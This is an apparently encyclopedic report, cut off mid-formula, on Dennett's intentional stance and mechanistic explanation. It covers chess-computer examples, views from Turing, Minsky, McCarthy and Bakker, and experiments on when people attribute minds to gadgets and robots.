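# Intentional stance versus mechanistic explanation: whether descriptions of mind survive knowledge of the causes

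## Three ways to predict what a system will do

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a person, an animal or a machine will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named the strategy in 1971. A mechanistic explanation shows how organised parts, acting on one another, produce the same behaviour. People use both every day. A motorist expects the car in front to turn off because its driver wants to leave the motorway, while a mechanic can explain the same turn by the steering column and the front wheels.

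Philosophers disagree about how the intentional stance relates to mechanistic explanation. Some hold that people speak of beliefs and desires only where the causes are too many or too well hidden to trace, so causal explanations should replace such talk as knowledge grows. Others hold that such talk describes something that causal knowledge would not replace. The dispute long concerned human beings and their brains, but it now also concerns language models, the AI systems that produce text, because researchers can inspect the processes inside them.

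In this report, an intentional description is any description of a system in terms of what it believes, wants, intends or is trying to do.

### What "intentional" means

In everyday English, an intentional act is one done on purpose, but philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something. "Intentionality is aboutness", as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) put it in *Intentionality*. For example, a belief can be about icebergs, which are not themselves about anything. The modern use goes back to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that all mental states, and only mental states, have this feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention, which is only one of the many states that are about something. A man who stumbles because he thought the staircase had ended does not stumble on purpose, but his belief about the staircase is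 still intentional in the philosophical sense.

Aboutness differs from ordinary relations between things. A person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one, but nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. Aboutness also depends on how the person thinks of the object. In an example from Dennett and Haugeland, Jones is the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whether or not he knows it. But someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister does not, in any ordinary sense, hope that the Mad Strangler will marry her. To predict that the brother will invite Jones to dinner, one has to know how Jones appears to him, which may be quite different from what Jones is.

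### The chess-playing computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced Dennett's three stances with the example of a chess-playing computer. Its human opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways.

From the physical stance, she predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would follow the energy of her typed move through every component until the machine printed its reply. Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor," though he thought it would work in principle. In practice, a whole game would involve more variables than any calculator could handle. The physical stance can also predict breakdowns, and people mostly reserve it for those, since it takes very little physics to predict that an unplugged computer will not answer.

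The design stance ignores most of that detail. The opponent finds out what the parts are for, assumes that each will perform its function, and works out the result. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the machine's reply without knowing what the machine is made of. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The design stance fails when a system breaks down, because it assumes that the parts are working. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, only the physical stance would help predict what it would do.

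The intentional stance doesn't require knowledge of the program either. The opponent assumes that the machine will work as its designers intended and that they designed it well enough to find the best move. She then has to work out its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and its information (where the pieces are now, and perhaps that she handles knights badly). Dennett's general rule is to ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose. The beliefs it ought to have are roughly all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available to it through experience. One starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption downward as its mistakes become apparent.

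This prediction depends on both assumptions, so it can fail if the machine breaks down or if a machine in perfect working order has a weakness in its design. It can also fail when both assumptions hold, because the predictor may misjudge what information the machine has, several moves may be equally good, or she may be the weaker player. As the machine gets better, she can more safely assume that it will find the best move, but she has more trouble working out which move that is.

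In 1971, Dennett set aside the question of whether a computer really has beliefs. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and remarked that calling these "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" would not change the calculation. He also called the choice of stance pragmatic, and said that the intentional stance is useful when it is fair to assume good design and the other two stances are impractical. He said more about what makes ascriptions of belief and desire true in his later account of real patterns.

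### One move from each stance

Dennett describes a chess computer as not taking its opponent's knight because it knows of a line of play that would then make it lose a rook, and it does not want that to happen. In an invented version of the position, the opponent leaves a knight undefended. If the machine's bishop takes it, the opponent can give check and then capture a rook once the machine's king has moved away. Players commonly count a knight as worth three pawns and a rook as worth five. Taking the knight therefore gains 3 and loses 5, a balance of −2, while a quiet move leaves the balance at 0.

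Someone taking the intentional stance can predict the move in a few seconds. They assume the machine wants to win, knows where the pieces are and can foresee the consequences of its moves, so they expect it to leave the knight alone.

Predicting the move from the design stance requires knowing how the program works. Suppose the program lists the legal moves, follows each for four half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one side), assumes that each side plays its best move, and adds up the pieces won and lost. The bishop's capture, the check, the king's move and the loss of the rook make exactly four half-moves. So the capture scores −2, the quiet move scores 0, and the program plays the quiet move. This prediction matches the first but takes far more work, because with about thirty legal moves a turn, there are some 800,000 lines of play over four half-moves.

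Someone using the physical stance would trace the currents through the machine and predict which characters it will print on the paper. The characters name the same move, but he could predict them without knowing that, or even that chess exists.

If the program instead follows each move for only two half-moves, it does not detect the loss of the rook. The capture scores +3, so the machine takes the knight. Because the machine is working as designed, the design stance predicts the capture correctly, but the intentional prediction fails because the design is poor. The opponent can correct that prediction by ascribing less information to the machine and assuming that it did not see the check coming. Dennett points out that people treat one another the same way. When someone does something unexpected, they first suppose that he had not heard or did not know, and only later doubt his reason. After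 enough corrections of this kind, however, the predictor is no longer relying on rationality. "It never looks more than two half-moves ahead" describes the program, and anyone who predicts from it is using the design stance.

If the program can again look four half-moves ahead, but the memory cell that holds the value of a rook is stuck at zero, the machine calculates the capture as 3 − 0 = +3 and takes the knight. The program as written would still score the capture at −2, so the design stance and the intentional stance both give the wrong prediction. Only someone who knows the physical state of that cell will predict the move correctly. She doesn't need to trace every current, because she can combine that fact with what she knows of the program.

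Dennett thought one person could, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against a machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. A programmer might replace the faulty cell in the morning, lengthen the search in the afternoon and play against the machine in the evening. Although she knows the program as well as anyone could, she still predicts its moves by asking herself what the best move would be, because she cannot run 800,000 lines in her head.

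### Mechanistic explanation and its levels

The stances are primarily ways of predicting. Mechanistic explanation is a way of explaining, and it does not correspond exactly to any one of them. Philosophers of science have broadly adopted a minimal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation shows how these parts give rise to the phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, find that researchers in the life sciences frequently explain phenomena this way. Instead of deriving the phenomenon from a law, the researchers present a model of the mechanism they think is responsible, often with diagrams and simulations.

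Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. In this sense, a thing is at a lower level than whatever it is a working part of. The chess computer has several such levels. Dennett observed that a designer may treat the program's strategy-generators and consequence-testers as the smallest functional parts, or the multipliers and dividers that do the arithmetic, or the transistors and switches. The physical condition of the materials lies below all of these.

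Somebody who claims to have detailed causal information about the machine could mean at least three things. He may know the program, in which case he can explain why the machine left the knight alone: one routine proposed the capture, a second found that it would lose the rook, and a third ranked it below the quiet move. This is already a mechanistic explanation, with parts, activities and organisation, though it doesn't mention silicon. He may instead know the circuits, and can show how they carry out the addition on which the ranking depends. Or he may know the physical state, which he would need to explain why a memory cell has stuck. Having one of these kinds of knowledge doesn't automatically give him the others. He couldn't learn from a complete list of voltages that the machine plays chess without a great deal of further work, and he couldn't learn about worn components from the program.

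For the same reason, mechanistic explanation differs from the design stance. The design stance presumes that the parts perform their functions, but the minimal definition of a mechanism does not mention functions. The process by which a stuck cell leads to a blunder is as much a mechanism as the process that leads to a good move. Mechanistic explanation also differs from the physical stance because it requires only the parts relevant to the phenomenon, not the whole physical state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a model has to convey something about how the mechanism works, but making it longer does not necessarily make it better. The entry thus rejects critics' charge that philosophers of mechanism believe more detail always improves an explanation.

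### Predicting and explaining

A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not explain it. The gas law lets us predict that a balloon will expand when it warms up, but to explain the expansion we have to describe the molecules striking the inside of the balloon harder than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses both cases to distinguish prediction from explanation. A model that gives only a system's inputs and outputs may predict perfectly without explaining the system's internal workings. Conversely, the programmer at the chessboard can explain exactly how her machine chooses its moves, but cannot use that knowledge to predict the next one in the time a game allows.

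Dennett was blunt about the limits of the intentional stance as an explanation. He offered to bet that if one asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. Winning this safe bet would reveal nothing about how mathematicians calculate, because the same prediction would hold for any Martians with whom we could converse. It assumes that those answering are competent and want to give the right answer. A psychology that relied only on such predictions would presuppose the intelligence it set out to explain.

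Intentional descriptions may still explain behaviour. An explanation can cite a cause without describing the mechanism. For example, smoking explains a case of lung cancer even to someone who doesn't know what happens in the cells. Beliefs and desires might explain behaviour in the same way, if they are among its causes. Intentional descriptions also give reasons, which are different from mechanisms. The fact that the capture would lose a rook is a reason against it because of what follows from that loss in chess. Some mechanism has to carry out the reasoning, but the logical relation between losing the rook and the verdict on the capture is not part of that mechanism.

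Dennett recommended that theorists of mind use intentional description provisionally. A scientist who calls a brain event a "signal" or a "command" assumes that something in the brain can read signals or obey commands. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, which the scientist repays by finding a mechanism that does the reading without understanding anything. He thought artificial intelligence research already worked this way. The programmer of a board game starts with a problem in intentional terms, such as how to get the computer to consider the right information, and ends with a program that lists positions and compares scores. She can then describe every step without the word "consider", though someone playing against the program may well go on using it.

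## The argument that intentional description is a fallback

The fallback argument holds that whenever people describe a system in terms of beliefs and wants, they do so because they cannot trace the causes of its behaviour, and that there is no longer good reason to accept these descriptions once somebody can. For example, a programmer who can describe every step of her chess program without the word "consider" may suspect that her opponents use the word only because they have never seen the program. The ideas behind the argument come from several writers, most of them pioneers of computing, who disagree about how much follows from them.

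### Machines that people understand

In a 1948 report quoted in the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's chapter on his view of free will, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a thing if they can explain and predict what it does. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. Turing added that people also feel little temptation when a thing seems to have little underlying plan, so ignorance alone does not prompt an intentional description. For example, people can't predict a roulette wheel, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to do something.

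Turing described a small chess experiment and said he had tried something like it. An operator, B, chooses moves by following a set of written rules. C, a rather poor player in another room, exchanges moves either with B or with A, another poor player, and may find it hard to tell which opponent he is playing. Because C has never seen the rules, he may well imagine an intelligent opponent even when the moves come from them. B looks up every move and so, by Turing's account, would have little temptation to imagine intelligence there.

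Turing later applied the point to brains in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). He remarked that anyone who could see causes and effects at work in a brain would regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made a similar claim about the will in 1965. He wrote in *Matter, Mind and Models* that someone who thoroughly understands a machine or a program feels no urge to attribute volition to it, while someone who understands it less well has to rely on an incomplete model. He also suggested how people come to believe in their own free will. When they ask how their minds work, they recognise rules in some areas and find none in others. They could attribute the rest to chance, but they dislike being subject to chance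 as much as to laws. So they add a third part, a will, about which they can say nothing definite. Whenever they notice a regularity in what the will does, they move it to the area of rules. On this account, the will covers whatever people have not yet explained, so it shrinks as they explain more.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, opened his 1966 paper on the program ELIZA with the saying that to explain is to explain away. ELIZA held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", it could find the words "you" and "me" and insert whatever stood between them into a ready-made reply, "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum observed that programs can dazzle even experienced people until someone explains them in plain language. Observers then think they could have written the program themselves, and no longer consider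 it intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA this way. ELIZA was an easy case because its rule ignored the verb's meaning and would have worked equally well on "you bore me" or "you owe me". People might be slower to stop considering a program intelligent if its explanation were less shallow.

### When the causes are hard to follow

Dennett's 1971 account seems to make the intentional stance a fallback by definition, since he recommended it for well-designed systems that the other two stances cannot handle in practice. He illustrated this with an imaginary planet where visitors find unfamiliar things that move about, multiply and seem to react to their surroundings. If the visitors have reason to think that natural selection has been at work, they can ascribe beliefs and desires to these creatures without opening any of them up. They do this by identifying the dangers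 and resources, then working out what such creatures would need and what information would help them get it.

Dennett went further about theories of behaviour. He thought that theorists should move from the intentional stance to the design stance whenever they could. He compared imperfect believers to poor chess players who keep making illegal moves without noticing. To predict what such players will actually do, one has to talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board, not about chess moves. Likewise, he wrote, anyone who wants to explain the actual behaviour of believers must "cease talking of belief". But he did not think this made intentional theories useless for other purposes. He considered economics, which assumes rationality, the social science with the greatest predictive power.

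In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguished whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. He considered it legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought that ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

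McCarthy's examples include the time-sharing systems of the day, which divided one computer among many users. If such a system refuses to run a user's program, it might believe that the user doesn't want to run it, that the program has just been run, or that the user has exceeded his quota. He noted that a technician can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works.

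He then considered a program for which we have the complete listing, and still found six reasons to ascribe beliefs to it:

- We usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and what we do know about it may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
- A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may not know enough about the program's surroundings to run one.
- Ascribing beliefs may lead to general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could provide.
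- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging.
- They may be the best way to express how this program differs from another.

McCarthy called all six reasons epistemological, meaning they arise from limits on our ability to acquire and use knowledge. This seems right for the slow simulation and the hidden state, but less so for the general statements and the comparison between programs, since a faster computer would not by itself supply either.

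McCarthy also suggested that the same limits may explain why people describe any system at a higher level. A programmer can ignore logic gates, and the designer of a computer can usually ignore the electrical properties of its transistors. If this makes intentional descriptions fallbacks, then descriptions of logic gates are fallbacks too, and few engineers expect to give those up. But McCarthy did see a difference that favours the fallback argument. The higher-level facts about a computer completely determine what will happen at that level, whereas the mental structure we ascribe to people is always a highly incomplete description, and we cannot fully predict what they will do from their beliefs and goals.

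In McCarthy's most ambitious example, the physics is completely known. The example is set in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, unchanged if exactly two are on, and off otherwise. Some patterns of cells can work as computers, so McCarthy imagined robots that are made of such patterns and know the rules and initial state of their world.

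A robot could calculate as much of its world's history as it liked, but more slowly than the events happened, so it would never catch up with the present. No shortcut could work for every pattern, because someone could build a robot that used the shortcut to predict its own behaviour and then did something else. McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would therefore have to predict its rivals by ascribing beliefs and purposes to them, though he admitted he had no idea how to prove it. His reasoning establishes that complete knowledge of the causes need not provide a usable prediction, but not that beliefs and purposes are the only substitute, since a robot that knew how its rivals' programs worked might predict many of their moves from the design stance.

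### Bakker's theory of intentional thinking

The Canadian novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker gives the argument an evolutionary basis. In his blog post *Enlightenment How?* (rsbakker, 2018), he calls causal thinking "source sensitive" because it predicts a system's behaviour from the actual sources of that behaviour, and intentional thinking "source-insensitive" because it makes reliable predictions without access to those sources.

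Our ancestors had to get along with one another without being able to see what went on in anyone's brain. Bakker told Krašovec and Bauer in *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips* that our ancestors evolved systems that leap to conclusions from small pieces of information. This takes very little energy, and it works because people belong to the same species and share much of their background, so a given cue usually goes with the same kind of behaviour. Bakker thinks that the complexity of human beings has so far protected this way of thinking from science.

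He does not expect the protection to last. In his view, the systems behind intentional thinking evolved to ignore causal information, so they break down when they have to deal with "the very information they're adapted to neglect". He calls the conflicts of intuition that result "crash space" and compares them to visual illusions. On his account, redefining free will cannot settle the dispute over it, just as deciding to see a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, in one orientation cannot stop it from flipping to the other. He expects such conflicts to multiply as causal explanations spread, and gives the example of students whom teachers once simply called lazy.

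Bakker also uses Spike Jonze's film *Her* to illustrate his theory. The audience first sees an operating system as a machine, then responds to it as a person named Samantha. When Samantha develops beyond what people can easily interpret, the audience can again see only a mechanism. But the audience has meanwhile learned nothing about how Samantha works. The example therefore fits Turing's remark about things with little apparent plan better than it fits the idea that causal knowledge undermines intentional description.

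Bakker regards his theory as empirical and expects neuroscience to show whether it is right. The theory seems to imply that people will get worse at using intentional descriptions as they learn more about the causes. McCarthy's view of machines with a known structure suggests the opposite. A chess player who learns how far ahead a program looks can ascribe beliefs to it more accurately.

Bakker (2017) argues in *From Scripture to Fantasy* that science has discredited intentional explanations almost everywhere in nature, and that human beings are part of nature too. He expects humans to be no exception, although he calls the question open. How much this history bears on people depends on why the earlier explanations failed. Attributing storms to an angry god did little to help sailors predict them, whereas people successfully predict one another's behaviour every day. Science's record of replacing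 explanations that predicted badly is therefore weak evidence that it will replace intentional explanations of people.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Together, these ideas suggest the following argument:

1. People use intentional description where causal analysis is out of reach.
2. Causal accounts are deeper, more general and more exact than intentional ones.
3. When two accounts cover the same behaviour, the weaker should yield to the stronger.
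4. Every person and every machine has a causal account.

The conclusion is that intentional description is provisional, and that people should give it up as causal accounts become available.

The chess computer's opponent thinks about what it wants because she cannot follow every line of play. According to the argument, anyone who has the program and enough time to run it should stop talking about what the machine wants. The same would apply to the opponent herself once someone had a good enough causal account of her brain.

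The argument needs its claim that people use intentional description because causal analysis is out of reach. If they used it for something that causal analysis cannot provide, a better causal analysis would give them no reason to stop. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied along these lines, holding that an intentional description can be justified by grouping together behaviours that no single mechanism covers. Causal analysis may also be out of reach for different reasons. If nobody has discovered the causes yet, research can help, but it cannot help McCarthy's robots, which already know all the physics of their world and cannot calculate fast enough.

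The second premise combines three comparisons, which need not all have the same result. Causal accounts are deeper because they can explain the intelligence we assume when we ascribe beliefs. They are also more exact, as the example of the chess computer's faulty memory cell showed. It is harder to show that they are more general. Dennett's prediction about seven times five, for instance, did not depend on how the mathematicians calculated.

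Dennett made a related point against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who tried to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs and desires. In Dennett's example, a mouse has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps and pressing a bar with its nose, and the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. A law that connects stimuli to bodily movements predicts that the mouse will take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants food and can see the bar will expect a fifth step. Skinner's laws concerned outward behaviour, and a good account of the mechanisms inside the mouse might still cover both situations. But avoiding intentional words does not by itself make an account more general.

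The third premise is a rule about what people ought to do with explanations, so brain science alone could not establish it. The rule is plausible for directly competing explanations, such as two theories of a planet's orbit, but Minsky gave a reason to doubt that it applies to intentional and causal descriptions. He thought a person's model of the world has two loosely separate parts, one for physical and mechanical matters and one for goals, meanings and social life. A unified scientific theory of both would be desirable, and he thought one would become available if research on artificial intelligence, control systems and the nervous system succeeded, but he maintained that people would still keep the two parts for practical reasons.

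Minsky compared psychological description to chemistry, which has survived as a separate science because the basic concepts of quantum theory are a little too remote for direct use in everyday chemical problems. He wrote that the basic concepts of neurophysiology would be "far too remote to be useful" for explaining ordinary mental events. He also expected an intelligent creature to need a special model of its own goals and problem-solving, and doubted that anything much simpler would help it understand other creatures of its kind. Minsky thus agreed that people rely on psychological descriptions because causal ones are impractical, but he did not expect science to change that.

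Turing did not always accept the fourth premise. In an early essay, "Nature of Spirit", he wrote that people have a will that can determine what the atoms do in some part of the brain, or perhaps all over it. Proudfoot finds no clear reference to uncaused events in his later work, which includes the hypothesis that brains are a sort of machine. The premise does not rule out chance. A computer that throws a die to choose its next step still has a causal account, and Turing declined to say that such a computer had free will. The premise also does not guarantee that anyone will ever have the causal account of a particular person, or be able to use it, so the time to give up intentional description may never come.

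### Four ways for a description to lose its grip

Saying that a causal account loosens the grip of an intentional description could mean four different things: that people feel less inclined to use the description, that it is less useful, that they have less warrant for it, or that it is false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer even to people who have measured both, so people can still feel inclined to call it longer when they no longer have warrant to. A false description can also be useful. Navigators can plot a course by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth.

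Turing's remarks of 1948 and 1952 are about what people are inclined to think, as is Minsky's remark about the urge to attribute volition. These are psychological claims that experiments can test. They cannot establish the fallback argument's conclusion without some further reason to think that people's inclinations are right.

Dennett and McCarthy were mainly concerned with usefulness, which depends on who is using the description and for what. Dennett thought the same machine could be best described intentionally by someone playing against it and causally by someone repairing it. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a machine becomes less useful as we learn how it works, but no less legitimate. Bakker predicts a more serious loss, because he thinks causal information can make intentional thinking fail at tasks where it used to work well, even when people have nothing to replace it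 with.

Weizenbaum thought that people who understood how ELIZA worked would be right to stop calling it intelligent, because they would see how little their earlier judgment had rested on. Minsky made a similar claim about the will, which he thought people add to their model of themselves without any definite information to put there. He did not extend this claim to goals and meanings, but Bakker extends it to philosophical theories of meaning, knowledge and the good. Bakker argues that systems for solving practical social problems cannot show what these things are, however well they help people get along.

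The four premises give people a reason to stop using an intentional description when they have a better one, but they don't show that the intentional description is false. A description that nobody needs may still be true, just as a kettle is still hot after a physicist has described the motion of every molecule in it. Bakker comes closest to claiming that intentional descriptions are false. He calls his approach to the human soul eliminativistic, and eliminativism is the view that a mature science of the brain will show that there are no beliefs and desires.

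Turing's view is harder to classify. He called intelligence an "emotional concept", and Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, takes this to mean that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it, as redness and beauty arguably do. An object is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, however it looks to anyone else. If intelligence works the same way, a machine need not stop being intelligent when people learn how it works. In her chapter on free will, Proudfoot finds a similar restriction on observers in Turing's later tests, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing wanted the interrogator to be an average person who was not an expert on machines. By that standard, C could judge whether the chess-playing rules were intelligent, but B would know too much about them.

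## Whether people see less mind in a thing once they know how it works

Psychologists can test the fallback argument's first premise, that people use intentional description when they cannot analyze the causes. The premise leads to two predictions, either of which could be right without the other. First, people should see more mind in things they cannot predict or explain. Second, they should see less once they are shown how the thing works, as Turing expected of the operator who looked up each chess move in his written rules. Most of the experiments test the first prediction, although the argument depends mostly on the second.

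### Unpredictable gadgets and robots

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) proposed that people credit nonhuman things with minds partly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. In their first study, 49 students rated how often their computers gave them trouble and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. Students who had more trouble tended to give higher ratings for mind (r = 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Among 63 other students, trouble also correlated with how much the computers seemed to have beliefs and desires, though more weakly (r = 0.34).

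These correlations could have other causes, such as how well the students knew their computers. The researchers therefore had 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets and varied whether each one behaved predictably. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some readers learned that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others learned only that it would do one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for intentions, consciousness, emotions and the like was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones. The paper reports a large standardised effect (d = 1.03), but the averages differ by a third of a point, about a third of the spread between participants, and both are close to "not at all".

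The gap was wider among 23 people who rated similar gadgets in a brain scanner. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, giving unpredictable ones 2.73 and predictable ones 1.58. The unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people use to think about other minds. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants weren't just speaking figuratively. But the region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, and four of the 23 gave every gadget the lowest rating.

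In another experiment, 55 museum visitors used a computer to ask a robot, Asimo, ten yes-or-no questions. Its answers came in random order. It said yes and no equally often to one group, yes eight times out of ten to another, and no eight times out of ten to a third. Visitors rated Asimo's mind at 1.87 out of 5 when its answers were evenly split, 1.57 when it mostly said yes and 1.26 when it mostly said no. Only the difference between the evenly split and mostly-no groups was statistically significant by itself. The result fits poorly with Turing's remark that people rarely imagine intelligence where they see little plan, although visitors may have looked for a plan because they expected sensible answers. It also raises a difficulty for the fallback argument. Visitors in all three groups felt they understood Asimo's thought process about equally well, so a felt lack of understanding does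 not seem to explain the difference in ratings.

Whether people see a mind in a thing may depend more on their need to predict it than on their ignorance of how it works. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people at a university six clips of a robot, each ending before the robot had finished its action. Some participants earned a dollar for each outcome they predicted correctly, while the rest made no predictions. Those who had to predict gave the robot an average mind rating of 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 from the others (d = 0.56). Both groups saw the same clips, so those who had to predict knew no less about the robot.

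*Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind* (2011) reports a similar effect in four experiments on how people judge the minds of outgroups. Two of the experiments asked Americans about China and Iran. When participants wanted to predict the group's actions rather than have friendly relations with it, they paid more attention to planning, thinking and intending than to feelings. Dennett would expect this, since he recommended the intentional stance as a method of prediction.

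Participants in these experiments were never told what was inside the machine. The two descriptions of Clocky differ in how much control the owner has, and neither mentions its motor or program. Being able to predict a device is also different from knowing how it works. An engineer may be unable to predict a device she built with a random element, while people who have never opened Dennett's alarm clock can predict what it will do. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) came closer to varying the explanation itself. Observers attributed significantly more agency to a small humanoid robot when its failure seemed to come from a lack of effort than when it seemed to come from a lack of ability. Both explain the failure, but only a lack of ability points to a limit of the machinery.

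The wider theory behind this work also calls for some caution. Three of the same researchers had earlier argued that loneliness leads people to see minds in pets, gadgets and gods, but a later preregistered study, reviewed by Peer Community in Registered Reports, failed to replicate that result. Loneliness is a different motive from the one studied here, but the experiments on unpredictability are also small.

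### Default or fallback

If people see more mind in puzzling things, the fallback view explains this by saying that they look for a cause first and turn to beliefs and desires when they can't find one. But they may instead see things as agents by default, in which case causal knowledge would have to override that default each time.

The standard evidence that people see minds by default is an animated film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed to participants in 1944. Geometric shapes move around a box, and almost every viewer described a human drama of anger or jealousy. The true causes of the movements are trivial, and no viewer thinks that a triangle has a brain. Heider later wrote, in a passage that Waytz and colleagues quote, that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when people see only movements, but acquires a unified structure when they see motives. A full account of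 how the film was made would not have explained it better to his viewers, because it would explain why each shape was where it was but would not by itself show that one shape was chasing another.

Fields (2014), in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, argues that the tendency to see agents by default develops in infancy. In one experiment he reviews, babies of six and a half months watched a featureless block go around an obstacle. Those who had seen it use two equally short routes looked longer when it later made a needless detour, as though they expected it to be efficient, but those who had seen only one route did not. Fields thinks that people later learn to replace agents with hidden mechanisms by a kind of analogy, which takes mental effort. Agents would therefore remain the easier explanation even for adults who know better. He also cites an experiment in which adults "irresistibly"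 saw malice in moving V shapes and became worse at keeping track of them.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), as Fields reports, found that professional physical scientists readily accept purpose-based explanations of natural phenomena when they have little time to answer, despite knowing a great deal about natural causes. Young children accept such explanations even without time pressure. In an earlier study by Kelemen, described in Lombrozo's *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (2010), most first- and second-graders thought that a rock was pointy to stop animals from sitting on it, rather than because bits of material had piled up.

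The scientists had causal knowledge, so their answers count against the idea that people resort to purposes only when the causes are unknown. A defender of the fallback argument can reply that the scientists, like McCarthy's robots, had no time for a causal analysis, though more research would not remove that obstacle. Purposes also differ from beliefs, since someone can agree that rain falls to water the plants without thinking that the rain believes anything.

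Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, argue that people explain droughts or undeserved misfortune by the thoughts of a god because they want an explanation and have no simpler causal one. On their account, this reasoning is slow and takes practice, and mechanistic explanations can replace it when they become available. They think this explains why religion's domain has shrunk as science has grown. They reject the popular theory that humans evolved an oversensitive detector of agents, which they say has gained no supporting evidence in almost thirty years. They cite findings that people faced with ambiguous cues are more likely to assume that no agent is present.

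They also deny that Heider and Simmel's viewers made a mistake. The experimenters had designed the shapes to move like agents, and viewers no longer see agents if even one of the cues is missing. On this account, the viewers were describing the scene they thought the experimenters wanted to portray. If so, the viewers used intentional description because it fitted what they saw, and the film is weak evidence for a bias and no evidence that people use such description as a fallback.

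The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different activities. Fields's strongest evidence is about watching things move, which takes seconds, whereas Willard and Russell-Wilks discuss explanations that people develop and pass on over generations. Knowledge of causes could displace those explanations while leaving people's responses to moving things largely unchanged. It does not always displace the explanations, however. Fields cites evidence from several cultures that adults regularly combine natural and supernatural causes to explain the same kinds of event.

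In 2013, the neuroscientist Anthony Jack and his colleagues reported that the brain networks people use for social reasoning and for mechanical reasoning suppress each other. If that is right, people may see less mind in a mechanism while they are thinking about how it works. Turing's operator might not be tempted to imagine intelligence in his rules simply because he is busy looking them up, and he might feel differently when he plays against them. An experimenter who measured only his first reaction would easily mistake a shift of attention for an effect of knowledge.

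### Choosing beliefs and purposes as explanations

People sometimes explain a thing by its purpose even when they have just learned its cause. In an earlier study that Lombrozo describes, participants read about an animal whose feathers turn blue because it eats blueberries, and whose blue feathers attract mates. When she asked why the animals have blue feathers, participants could mention the blueberries, the mates or both. Those who mentioned the mates later gave less weight to eating blueberries when deciding whether something was an animal of that kind.

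Lombrozo's 2010 experiments suggest that explanations by purpose and by mechanism lead people to different judgments about causes. Suppose a bodyguard is about to intercept a bullet when a bystander accidentally trips him, and the target dies. The death depends on the bystander, because without him the bodyguard would have stopped the bullet, but nothing physical passes from the bystander to the victim. Lombrozo found that people who think of events in terms of goals or functions mainly consider what the outcome depends on, while people who think in terms of mechanisms also consider whether there is a physical connection. This gives some support to the idea that explanations by purpose serve a different function from mechanistic ones, though many of her cases involved artifacts or biological traits rather than beliefs.

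Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied beliefs directly. They had 41 people watch a character in a computer game search boxes for the keys to a treasure. After each scene, participants ranked three statements about what the player believed by how natural it would be to say them. The researchers then compared these rankings with several possible measures of a good statement. One was accuracy, the probability that the player really had the belief. Another was informativity, or how much the statement would tell a listener. The third was causal relevance, which they calculated as follows:

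Causal relevance = [(1 − *n*) × necessity]^*a* × [*n* × sufficiency]^*b*

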